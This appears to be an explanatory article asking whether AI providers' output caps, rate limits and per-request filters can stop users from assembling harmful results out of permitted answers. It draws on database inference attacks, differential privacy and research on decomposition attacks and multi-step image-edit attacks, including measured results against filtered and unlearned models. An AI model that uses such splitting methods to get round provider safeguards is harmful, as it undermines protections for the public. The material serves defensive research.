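# Do limits on AI outputs hold when users combine many permitted outputs into one harmful whole?

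## What are capability caps, and what are they meant to prevent?

A capability cap is a fixed limit on what an AI model returns to a user. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their largest models on their own computers, and people use these models through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers). Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can restrict what comes back. It can limit the length of an answer or video clip, limit how much an account receives in a given time, or refuse some requests.

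Providers have cited safety as a reason for all of these since they began selling access to language models. But users keep the answers they receive and can combine them on their own machines, where the provider cannot see what they do. A limit on one answer does not directly limit what users can produce by combining a hundred answers. Whether a cap still prevents harm therefore depends on what it restricts and what kind of harm the provider wanted to stop.

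### Size caps, rate limits and per-request filters

A size cap limits the length, duration or resolution of one output. Video models have tight caps. According to Google Cloud's *Extend videos*, each request to extend a clip with Gemini Omni, one of Google's video models, adds between 3 and 10 seconds, and the software joins the new footage to as much as the last 30 seconds of the old. Veo, another Google model, adds 7 seconds at a time. A new clip from Veo 3.1 lasts 8 seconds, according to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*. Text models have much looser caps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of the company's large models, gives a maximum of 128,000 tokens for one answer, roughly the length of a novel. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Developers who build an app on such a model can set a far lower cap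 for their users.

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account may make, or how much output it may receive, in a given time. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the lowest standard tier may send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and receive up to 100,000 tokens of output a minute. On the highest tier with published limits, the figures are 13,000 requests and 800,000 tokens. Anthropic applies these limits to the customer's whole organisation and adds a monthly spending cap, which runs from $500 on the lowest of these tiers to $200,000 on the highest. The per-minute allowance refills continuously, so a customer who hits the limit usually waits only a short time.

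A per-request filter is a refusal rule or a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) that checks each request or answer on its own. Google's *Safety settings* describes one that lets developers choose a threshold for each category of content, such as harassment or hate speech. The filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as high, medium, low or negligible, regardless of how severe the harm would be, and the API returns an error if the rating reaches the threshold. Google leaves these adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but it always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children.

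A filter can send a request to another model instead of blocking it outright. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and most of the requests they stop go to a less capable model, which may answer them.

### Telling a safety cap from a cost cap

Many caps have little to do with safety. Longer videos take more computing power, which providers have to ration because they have a limited number of chips. Google Cloud lists Veo's 7-second extension length as a technical specification, alongside the frame rate and file format. This cap would make little sense as a safeguard against long videos, since the same product joins the clips together.

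Rate limits are harder to classify because providers give several reasons for them. Anthropic cites misuse and capacity management, and also mentions accidental overspending and fair sharing among customers. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against abuse, fair access and managing server load. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it. Such an attack on the service doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a limit that stops it may not stop someone from collecting harmful text at a moderate pace.

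What it takes to lift a cap can indicate its purpose. OpenAI automatically raises its rate limits as an organisation buys credit, from 1 million tokens a minute on its main models after $5 of purchases to 40 million after $500. Buying credit is not enough to lift the company's biology safeguards. A developer who needs a less restricted model for life sciences work has to meet the criteria of a special access programme, as OpenAI explains in its guide to safety checks. The consequences also differ. A customer who exceeds an ordinary rate limit gets an error and can try again shortly, while one who sets off a safety classifier may get a warning, a weaker model or, after repeated offences, a closed account. Another clue is whether the cap depends on content, since an 8-second limit on video length applies equally to a cooking video and a forged news report.

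These clues can mislead. Anthropic starts some new customers below its standard rate limits and raises the limits as they build up a history. The company describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse, though it looks like ordinary commercial caution. Conversely, OpenAI remarked in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that rate limits meant to curb spam and misleading content also helped customers control their spending.

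### The safety reasons providers have given

The argument for size caps goes back to the first commercial API for a large language model. When OpenAI (2020) announced access to GPT-3, it said the riskiest applications were open-ended ones that let users generate large amounts of text on any subject with little effort. It listed constraints that could make them safer, including limits on the length of inputs and outputs, content filters, active monitoring, restrictions on who could use the application and a human reviewer in the loop. By the following spring, OpenAI required developers to add safety measures, such as rate limits, user verification or human review, before they could launch (*GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, 2021). It had also built an early filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and it accepted a higher rate of false alarms to be cautious.

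OpenAI's view of output length changed over two years of experience. It had capped length because earlier influence operations relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand. In its 2022 account, OpenAI described token quotas and rate limits as ways to track how customers used the models, and it described a small pilot to find out when it could safely allow long-form writing. In the pilot, the length caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that amplify misleading content, or drive engagement with it, might be the greater danger. The misuse it caught included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, neither of which needs much length.

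This is unusually direct evidence from a provider about its own cap, but it is thin. OpenAI published no figures, only a few customers took part, and the company counted policy violations without testing whether anybody was combining short answers into long ones. The result still suggests that OpenAI chose its cap to prevent one form of misuse it had imagined, then encountered others.

Rate limits and filters remained part of the official advice in June 2022, when OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended both as ways to enforce usage rules. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Safety best practices*, still recommends size caps, on the grounds that limiting the number of output tokens "helps reduce the chance of misuse". Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* gives similar advice about the length of inputs and outputs.

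The advice is easier to reconcile with the 2022 finding given that both guides are written for people who build a particular application, such as an assistant that answers questions about a shop's deliveries. Microsoft adds, in its transparency note on the same models, that longer outputs are more likely to contain offensive or harmful text, and that length limits help an application stay on task. A shop assistant that can write only a paragraph is less likely to produce something embarrassing and is less useful to someone who wants free essays. These are sensible reasons for a cap, but they concern accidents and casual misuse, and do not show that a cap would stop a user who is willing to ask many times.

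Filters have a more serious justification. Anthropic accepts that its biology classifiers block some legitimate work, because misuse of Fable in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Here the provider does have a determined adversary in mind, and what such a person can assemble from permitted answers matters far more.

### Decomposition, composition and jailbreaks

Suppose an assistant returns at most 300 words at a time and a student wants a 3,000-word report on the history of canals. The student asks for an outline with ten parts, requests each part separately, and pastes the ten answers into one document. The cap works as designed, since no answer exceeds 300 words, but the student still gets the full report. Splitting a task into smaller requests that would each be allowed alone is called decomposition, and joining the answers into the whole is called composition.

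The cap did make extra work for the student. Ten answers written separately may repeat or contradict one another, so somebody has to edit them into a consistent whole. For a report on canals, this takes half an hour. For a technical project, it could be most of the work, because the person has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. How much a cap protects in practice depends a good deal on how hard the pieces are to combine and whether the user has a program to do it.

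A decomposition attack uses the same two steps to obtain something the provider would refuse to give directly. It differs from a jailbreak, which makes the model produce an output that the provider forbids. Google defines jailbreak prompts as prompts "designed to bypass safety filters", and when one succeeds, the record contains a forbidden answer that an investigator could find and a better filter could have blocked. After a decomposition attack there may be no such answer, because the filter checked every request and applied its standard correctly each time.

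Jailbreaks and decomposition attacks therefore call for different remedies. A provider can respond to a jailbreak by training the model or the classifier to recognise the trick. Refusing the pieces of a decomposition attack, however, also means refusing everyone who wants one of them for an ordinary purpose. Careless filters are not the only cause of the problem, since a formal proof shows that individually permissible answers can add up to a forbidden one. An attacker can also combine the two methods by using a jailbreak for the one piece that a filter would have stopped.

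### How a whole can be harmful

Sometimes a single output is harmful without being combined with others, such as a credible threat against a named person or a forged image of a politician committing a crime. Per-request filters address this case, and how well they work depends on how accurately they classify. A size cap helps only when the harm depends on length, as with the long misleading articles that initially worried OpenAI.

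In other cases the harm comes from volume. Fifty thousand fake product reviews can make a whole site's ratings worthless, even though each one alone would mislead only a few shoppers. A filter checking a single bland review has little reason to block it. Rate limits are the cap suited to this case, if they are set low enough. An allowance of 100,000 output tokens a minute lets a customer generate about a thousand 75-word reviews in that time, and continue for as long as the budget lasts. OpenAI's guide to rate limits advises developers to set a quota for each of their own users, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. OpenAI's own limits apply to organisations and projects, so they do not single out one heavy user within a large customer.

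A harmful whole can also consist entirely of harmless pieces, such as a dossier of innocuous facts that together expose a private person to a stalker. None of the three caps directly addresses this case. The filter would not block any one piece, since each is harmless. The rate limit matters only if the task needs a great many pieces, and a dozen requests would fall well below the limits that providers publish. The size cap may force the user to request more, smaller pieces, which takes longer but produces the same whole.

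Real misuse can combine different kinds of output. A disinformation campaign might need a large volume of posts, a few forged images that a filter should catch, and a plan drawn from ordinary marketing advice. A cap that stops one component may still be worth having if the others are of little use without that component.

### Stateless and stateful defences

A defence is stateless if it judges each request alone and stateful if it also uses earlier requests. Per-request filters are stateless, but a single request can contain a lot. The checks that Anthropic runs on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Such a check can detect a pattern within one long conversation, but it has much less evidence if the user spreads the pieces over several unconnected conversations.

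A rate limit depends on how many requests an account has made recently, such as 3,999 in the past minute, but not on what those requests were for.

OpenAI's safety checks go further by combining a stateless judgement of each request with a stateful tally of the risky ones. OpenAI sorts each request to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. An earlier version of an OpenAI help page described a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, in which many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity could lead OpenAI to run extra checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. The later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer explains that trigger. This kind of tally helps against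 someone who keeps trying forbidden requests until one gets through. It does much less against a careful decomposition attack, because pieces that each look harmless add nothing to the count. To catch such an attack, the provider would have to read the requests together and work out what they are for.

That requires a stored record. For organisations that use its API with zero data retention, OpenAI blocks some individual requests in addition to its usual measures against cyber misuse. This is probably because a provider with no stored history has to make more of its decisions one request at a time.

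## Why can permitted answers add up to a forbidden one?

Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database holds records about individuals, such as census returns or a payroll, but answers only questions about groups, such as how many people match a description or what their total salary is. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton stated the goal that no series of questions should let a user work out exact information about any individual. But the usual safeguard checked each question separately, refusing those that matched too few people.

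### How two totals reveal one salary

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this safeguard almost always fails. In their example, a database holds the payroll of 12 people at an invented university and refuses any question that matches fewer than two people or more than ten. The upper limit stops a user from subtracting the total for 11 people from the total for all 12 to work out the remaining person's pay.

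Someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a professor of computer science. The database refuses a direct question because it matches only one person. But it will give the total salary of the five women ($90,000) and the total for the four who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Both questions complied with the rule, and the database worked as its designers intended.

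This method requires some knowledge of the person and a new pair of questions for each target. Denning and colleagues also found a general version that requires neither. The user picks a moderately sized group, such as the men on the payroll, adds it to a forbidden question so that the question matches enough people, then subtracts the group's contribution. After two questions to set this up, the user can get any figure in the database with at most four more. Almost all databases contain a suitable group, and it is usually easy to find.

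Raising the minimum group size does not solve the problem. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make the database useless for statistics and still leave the records exposed. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer explained that even an innocuous statistic contains "small vestiges" of the data behind it, so a user who correlates enough statistics can recover the data. This is a close precedent for capability caps, since the database owner also put a fixed limit on each answer and left users free to combine answers.

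### Adding up the leakage

Every useful answer leaks a little information. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework introduced in 2006, measures the leak from each answer and limits the total. The database adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person's record affected it. An answer has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if changing one person's record changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. When ε is 0.05, the factor is about 1.05, so the published total is nearly as likely with Dodd's real salary as with an invented one.

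Privacy losses add up across answers. Twenty answers with a loss (ε) of 0.05 each have a combined loss of at most 1, which means one person's data can change the probability of any given set of answers by a factor of at most about 2.7. The data's owner therefore sets a total budget in advance. In teaching slides from OpenDP, a project that develops software for differential privacy, the system subtracts each answer's ε from the budget and refuses any question whose ε would exceed what is left.

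Adding up the privacy loss from each answer can overstate the total. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes a tighter rule, under which the total can grow more slowly than the number of answers if the data owner accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) worked out exactly how fast privacy can degrade and showed that some systems do degrade that fast, so no general rule can give a stronger guarantee. Differential privacy is practical enough that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have adopted it, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

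The guarantee also holds whatever the user already knows, which matters because people combine published figures with other sources. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* gives the example of an employer who could add public records or social media posts to a set of health statistics. An argument that one figure is harmless because the employer knows little else fails once the employer knows more.

### Limits on judging one answer

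David Glukhov of the University of Toronto and several colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models. In *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), they argued that providers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem and that better classifiers alone will not solve it. The conference version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), starts with how well a filter can judge even a single answer.

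A filter that judges meaning sometimes has to predict what a piece of code will do. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack, such as acting as malware.

Rice's theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones, but it has less force in practice than this may suggest. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, and that attackers may be unable to find the cases that defeat a filter. A provider can also block every program that its filter cannot analyse.

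Their next proof does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies. A harmful text is just as harmful in code to someone who can decode it, so a consistent filter has to block both versions. But any innocent-looking text could be a harmful text written in some code. A filter without access to the user's code cannot rule this out, so it must either block everything or allow everything.

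The proof's logic is sound, but it assumes that a filter should block any answer that could contain a hidden message, and most providers would tolerate a small risk. Glukhov and colleagues note that the proof does not cover filters that check the request as well as the answer.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) show in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that a filter's computing power also limits what it can catch. Providers usually make a filter much smaller than the model it protects, to save time and money. The paper uses time-lock puzzles, cryptographic devices that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. It proves that, for some models, an attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks ordinary to any filter significantly faster than the model. A related theorem extends this result to filters on answers, including those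 that run for longer than the model, when harm is difficult to judge. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

These proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, and they show that such models can exist, not that today's models are among them. In an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conceded that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their work bears on composition only indirectly, because it is about single requests. If a harmful task includes one piece that is harmful in itself, a provider might be able to stop the whole task by catching that piece, but a filter that uses little compute cannot guarantee that it will catch it.

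### Rebuilding a forbidden output from permitted pieces

Even if a filter judged every single answer perfectly, users could still combine permitted answers into a forbidden one. In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. A filter can check that each piece is permitted but not what S produces, because the user asks for the pieces in separate conversations and then applies S elsewhere.

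Any text can be divided into permitted pieces if the pieces are small enough, because to write at all, a model must be permitted to write letters. Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a filter that allows only two distinguishable answers. Those answers can carry one bit of information, as "yes" and "no" do, and a string of bits can represent any text. In principle, then, an output filter can give an absolute guarantee only if it allows a single answer, which would make the model useless.

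The student's 3,000-word report on canals would take 144,000 answers to produce this way, since it would have about 18,000 characters at eight bits each. The requests would also look unusual, so a filter on requests could detect them.

Checking the combinations in advance would be hard even if a provider restricted its model to a list of 1,000 approved answers, because the list would contain more than eight trillion different groups of five.

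Glukhov and colleagues point out a weakness in their own argument, which is that a user who knows how to order the letters of a forbidden text already knows the text and learns nothing from the model. A decomposition attack is dangerous only if the user knows enough of the structure to ask for the right pieces and still learns something from them. Proving that permitted pieces can form a forbidden text therefore does not show how much the model contributed.

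### Measuring what the user learns

The group's next paper, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two kinds of attacker by what counts as success. A "security adversary", such as someone who uses a jailbreak, either gets a forbidden output or does not. An "inferential adversary" wants to know the answer to a harmful question and can succeed by degrees, as a series of permitted answers makes the right conclusion more and more likely.

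Take a harmful question with one correct answer. Let p(before) be the probability that the user assigns to that answer before consulting the model, and p(after) the probability afterwards. The leakage is then

leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a user faces four options and has no idea which is right, so p(before) is 0.25. After several answers from the model, the user gives the correct option a probability of 0.9. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3.6 and its logarithm is 1.28, so the leakage is 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15 nats. If the user had become certain of the correct option, the leakage would have been about 1.39 nats.

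Multiplying by p(after) keeps the measure from exaggerating small changes. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score. With the extra factor, the first scores 1.98 nats and the second 0.02, which makes sense because the second user still has almost no idea of the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over all the answers a model might give, since its answers vary. If a question has several harmful answers, they add up the leakage for each. They ignore increases in the user's confidence in harmless answers, because an attacker who becomes certain of something false and harmless has learned nothing dangerous. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, would include such increases.

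### From one answer to many

To guarantee safety, a provider has to limit the worst case. Glukhov and colleagues call a defence an information censorship mechanism if it keeps the expected leakage about a harmful question at or below a bound ε. The bound has to hold for every set of requests the user could make and every state of prior knowledge the provider considers possible.

Nobody could check every possible set of 20 requests. The paper therefore proves a composition theorem, which starts from a bound on single answers. If a defence keeps each answer's leakage to at most ε, then for k answers

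total leakage ≤ kε + a dependence term

The first part is the same addition as in differential privacy. The dependence term measures how closely the answers are related once the truth about the harmful question is fixed. The theorem needs this term because answers that reveal nothing separately can still reveal the secret when combined. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One answer is a random digit, and another is the last digit of that random digit plus the secret. Neither answer reveals anything alone, so ε could be zero, but anyone with both can recover the secret by subtraction.

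The dependence term is zero if the answers are independent given the truth, or if each follows from the truth by a fixed rule. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold when the model encodes a single true answer and everything it returns follows from that answer. Total leakage is then at most k times ε.

The theorem is about stateless defences, since it assumes that the user can put each request in a fresh conversation. Someone still has to hold the user to k requests, because a defence that leaks at most 0.05 nats per answer sets no fixed limit on the total leakage if the user can keep asking.

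### The price of a guarantee

The paper includes a simple defence that meets the bound. It adapts a method that survey researchers use to protect people who answer sensitive questions. For each request, the provider returns the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. The share of requests that get a real answer is

t = ε / (the largest leakage that any single answer could cause)

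with a maximum of 1.

Suppose a provider will tolerate a total leakage of 1 nat, a little less than in the example with four options, and lets each user ask 20 questions with independent answers. Each answer may then leak 0.05 nats. If the most revealing single answer would leak 0.5 nats, t is 0.1, and the provider must withhold nine answers in ten. The user receives two real answers on average. If the provider allows 200 questions instead, t falls to 0.01, and the user still receives two on average. The defence therefore works like a cap of about two answers per person, however many questions each person may ask.

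If blank answers don't help ordinary users, the model loses nine-tenths of its usefulness wherever the provider applies the defence. The provider could apply it only to sensitive subjects, but would then have to recognise them reliably, which is the original difficulty with filters.

The guarantee also limits only the average, not what each user receives. If each of 20 questions had a one-in-ten chance of being answered, about 32 per cent of users would receive three or more answers. Three answers that each leaked 0.5 nats could exceed the budget.

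Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on usefulness for every defence that meets their bound, although a less crude defence than random withholding might preserve more usefulness. An ordinary user can learn at most the sum of ε and two other quantities from an answer. The first is how uncertain the user's question would remain if the answer to the attacker's question were known. The second is how far the answer would move an attacker towards harmless conclusions.

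A nurse may ask what dose of a medicine is dangerous, and a poisoner may want the same fact. Answering the poisoner's question would also fully answer the nurse's, so if the poisoner is only allowed to learn a limited amount, the nurse can learn little more than that.

### An early experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition on models from 2024, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Experts did not consider the questions themselves explicitly dangerous, but the researchers selected 744 that at least one of two automatic filters classed as unsafe: 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity.

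Three small open models acted as attackers. Each first answered a question on its own, then asked a larger model up to six simpler questions and answered again. Filters screened the requests and replies, and the attacker got nothing back if a filter flagged either one. Of the four larger models, two were ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters, one had extra training in refusal, and one had gone through "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. For comparison, the small models also attacked with PAIR, an automated jailbreak.

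Decomposition leaked more information on average than the jailbreak and was flagged less often. In one case, the attacker's belief in the correct answer rose from 10 to 98.5 per cent. Decomposition also still worked against the model that had undergone unlearning, even though that model's score on the full set of biology questions had dropped from 82 to 44 per cent. Perhaps the simpler questions drew on general knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

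*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, reported averages from a smaller trial with 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions. The only target was the ordinary Llama model.

| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Alarms per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
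| Mistral 7B | PAIR jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition did better in all four comparisons, though for Mistral on chemistry the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32). The alarm rates matter as much as the leakage, because a provider that closes accounts after repeated alarms would have had far less reason to notice the decomposition attacks.

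The test was multiple choice, so the attacker only had to pick the correct answer from the options, which is much easier than completing a harmful project. The researchers also compared each attacker only with its own unaided guess, so the results do not show how much it could have learned from a search engine.

Some attacks failed. The small models often wrote questions that made no sense without the original context, a weakness that better models could overcome. Other failures came from questions that asked for a single fact with no simpler parts, which the attacker sometimes just repeated instead of dividing. A filter that recognises such a fact can still protect it, at least from this kind of attack.

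### Applying the theory to caps

The composition theorem uses the arithmetic of differential privacy, but AI providers lack much of what they would need to use it. A database owner knows which records to protect and can calculate how far one person can shift a result. For example, adding one person changes a headcount by exactly one. An AI provider would need a list of harmful questions and their harmful answers, and the guarantee would not cover any harm missing from the list. Also, no one knows how to find the most revealing answer that a large model could give to any possible prompt.

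The provider would also have to estimate what its users already know, which differential privacy does not require. The estimate matters because raising a user's belief from 0.25 to 0.9 leaks 1.15 nats, while raising it from one in a million to 0.9 leaks 12.3. If the provider allows for users who know that little, random withholding would block nearly everything. If it assumes users are well informed, it can answer more freely, but a beginner may learn far more than the bound was meant to allow.

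The theorem gives a worst-case bound, so it can also overstate the danger. Twenty answers that repeat one fact leak little more than a single answer, yet the formula counts all 20 in full. A high kε means that the provider has no guarantee, but it isn't evidence that an attack would work. The measure also suits harms that depend on knowledge better than harms that depend on labour. An expert programmer who saves a month of work may learn almost nothing, and someone who orders 50,000 fake reviews is not trying to learn anything.

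Where the formula applies, a per-request filter can lower ε, the amount each answer reveals, and a rate limit can lower k, the number of answers. A guarantee of this kind needs both caps, and k has to include every answer one person receives across all their accounts.

A cap on output size protects less than it seems to when the harm lies in a fact, because dangerous facts can be short. Identifying the right option out of four takes two bits, a quarter of what a computer normally uses to store one letter. A cap tight enough to block those two bits would leave no room for a useful answer.

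The database attack and the 2024 proof establish that checking answers one at a time cannot, in general, guarantee that the combined result is safe. They do not show how much a particular cap protects against a particular task, which depends on how much real answers reveal, how many of them the task requires, and whether the user can put them together. Researchers have to measure these factors with actual models and tasks, and a multiple-choice test captures very little of the work of combining answers.

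## Do limits on length, duration and resolution hold?

A size cap adds little work for users who join pieces of text. Joining video clips takes a good deal more effort, but the companies that cap clip length also sell tools that do much of it.

### Joining text and speech

The parts of a long document have to agree on names, dates and terms. A size cap makes this only slightly harder, because it restricts what the model writes, and users can usually send much more than they receive. The student with the 3,000-word report on canals could paste the finished parts into each new request so that the model continues from them. Over ten requests, the student would send about 13,500 words of earlier text, or 18,000 tokens, which is a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra can write in a single answer.

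Revising the whole report is harder because a corrected version would exceed the 300-word cap. But the student can ask for a short list of contradictions and fix them by hand, or give the draft to another model with a looser cap. The parts of a program must agree more closely than the parts of a report, because a program can fail if two parts use different names for the same thing, but running the program reveals many of these errors.

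Speech clips that are joined together have to match in voice, pace, mood and background sound. Speech services generally let customers use the same voice in every request, and clips can be joined at the pauses between sentences. Speech in generated video is harder to match, because the model may make up a voice for each character. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, earlier models read only the final second of a clip when extending it, while Omni 1.1 reads up to 10 seconds. If a character was silent in that final second, an earlier model would have had no voice to copy.

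### Video tools that remove the cap

Two clips joined into one scene need the same people, clothes, setting and light, and any movement must continue from one clip to the next. When a model generates the clips separately, a coat may change colour or a door may move. Google and OpenAI have both offered features that reduce this problem by extending an existing clip.

| Model | Longest clip from one request | Extension | Highest resolution |
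|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 8 seconds | 7 seconds at a time, up to 148 seconds in total | 4K (720p for extended video) |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 10 seconds | 10 seconds at a time, up to 40 seconds in total | 4K |
| Sora 2 | 12 seconds | Available | 1792 × 1024 |

Google lets developers extend a Veo clip up to 20 times and returns the result as a single file of up to 148 seconds. The extensions must be made one after another, and each request takes between 11 seconds and 6 minutes, so a full-length video takes roughly 4 minutes to 2 hours. Google told developers in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* that their story was "no longer limited by the original generation". OpenAI also planned for joined clips in its interface for Sora 2, which reports the "stitched total duration" of an extended video. OpenAI has since marked its video commands as deprecated,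 which warns developers to stop relying on them.

Extended videos are still capped at 40 and 148 seconds, but anyone with editing software can join several of them. The joins can be visible, because films and news reports normally cut from one short shot to another, but the person or place has to stay the same across shots. Veo accepts up to three reference images for this purpose. It also lets the user specify the first and last frame of a clip, so that one shot can begin where another ended.

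The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) described Google's original 10-second cap on clips as a deployment decision and said that the model could exceed it. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* also gave ease of deployment as the reason. Google did not present the cap as a safeguard, though it did hold back a feature for safety testing, the ability to change the speech in a video. OpenAI's early caps on text, by contrast, were partly a safety measure.

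Google raised its cap on clip length to 15 seconds in November 2026, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026).

### Enlarging a small image

A user who wants a larger picture than the model will return can assemble it from tiles or enlarge a small one. Tiles take planning because they must match along every edge and share the same perspective and light. Enlargement takes almost no planning, and some products include it. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* notes that Omni 1.1 produces its 1080p and 4K video by upscaling, in which software adds detail to a smaller original.

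A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so software that upscales from 720p to 4K has to generate eight of every nine pixels. This hardly matters for a forged photograph, since the pores on a face only have to look plausible. It matters more if the harm depends on accurate fine detail, such as the measurements on a technical drawing, because upscaling cannot recover a number that was illegible in the original.

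Veo makes 4K clips of 8 seconds and extends video only at 720p, so a user who wants a long 4K video has to enlarge the extended version with another tool. Still images often don't need enlarging. Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image model released in November 2025, already offered pictures in 4K, which is more detail than a post on a phone screen can show.

### Why repeated edits go wrong

A user can also build one image through a series of edits, each starting from the last result. Small errors then accumulate. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) lists symptoms including faces that lose their likeness, shifting colours and textures that become too smooth. This unintended drift limits how many edits a user can usefully combine.

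Repeated edits still caused unwanted changes to images in late 2026. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran repeated edits with Qwen-Image-Edit, a strong open model. In their example, the first edit redrew parts of the scene that should have stayed the same, and further edits zoomed in and repainted the scene. *Edit-R2* (2026) gives examples of a different failure, in which GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana 2 did not carry out some of the later instructions in a session.

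Both papers offer remedies. *Edit-R2* trains the model to stay consistent over a whole session. Jiang and colleagues restrict each edit to a chosen area, keep every pixel outside it identical to the original, and accept a result only if it passes separate tests for progress, drift and quality. When software chose the area and those tests were not used, 48 per cent of turns altered a face or piece of text that should have been protected. The full method cut this to 2 per cent, but it completed the requested edit within all the constraints only 53 per cent of the time. Long chains of edits therefore still need someone to discard failures and try again.

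*Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* acknowledges that fixing drift could also help people make more realistic and persistent forgeries, including impersonations. A provider that relied on drift to limit misuse would be relying on a defect its customers want fixed.

### Do filters judge the finished image?

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users build a harmful image in stages. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful images and turned each into several kinds of task, including a direct request for the image and a series of four requests, each apparently harmless, that created a picture and then edited it three times. Three AI models judged the results, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

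| Model | Harmful results, direct request | Harmful results, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 17.4% |

The two commercial models produced harmful images more often in four steps. All eight open models that could perform both tasks, including the three in the table, did so less often. A likely explanation is that splitting a task triggers fewer refusals but adds edits that can go wrong. Open models seldom refuse in the first place, so splitting gains the attacker little. On the commercial models, avoiding refusals slightly outweighed the risk of failed edits, and less drift would make splitting more effective.

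The models date from 2025, and the increases of 5 and 10 percentage points are modest. The direct requests were also written to avoid being too explicit, since more explicit requests would have been easier to refuse. Even so, the test undermines the idea that a filter will catch the finished image because it is the last output in the series. Lee and colleagues found that separate safety systems did all the blocking of image requests in the commercial systems, and that the image models themselves never declined in words.

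One weakness of such systems may be how they judge whether an edit is safe. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) paired 660 safe and unsafe images with nine instructions each and submitted all 5,940 pairs to four editing systems. The systems' safety decisions did not weigh the text and image together. The study covered single edits and recorded only whether the system allowed them. The finding matters more for a series of edits, because by the fourth edit most of the content is in the image and the instruction may be only a few harmless words.

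A provider cannot judge the finished image if the user completes it elsewhere. Jones and colleagues did this in an experiment that combined a filtered image model with an unfiltered one.

### Harm in the order of frames

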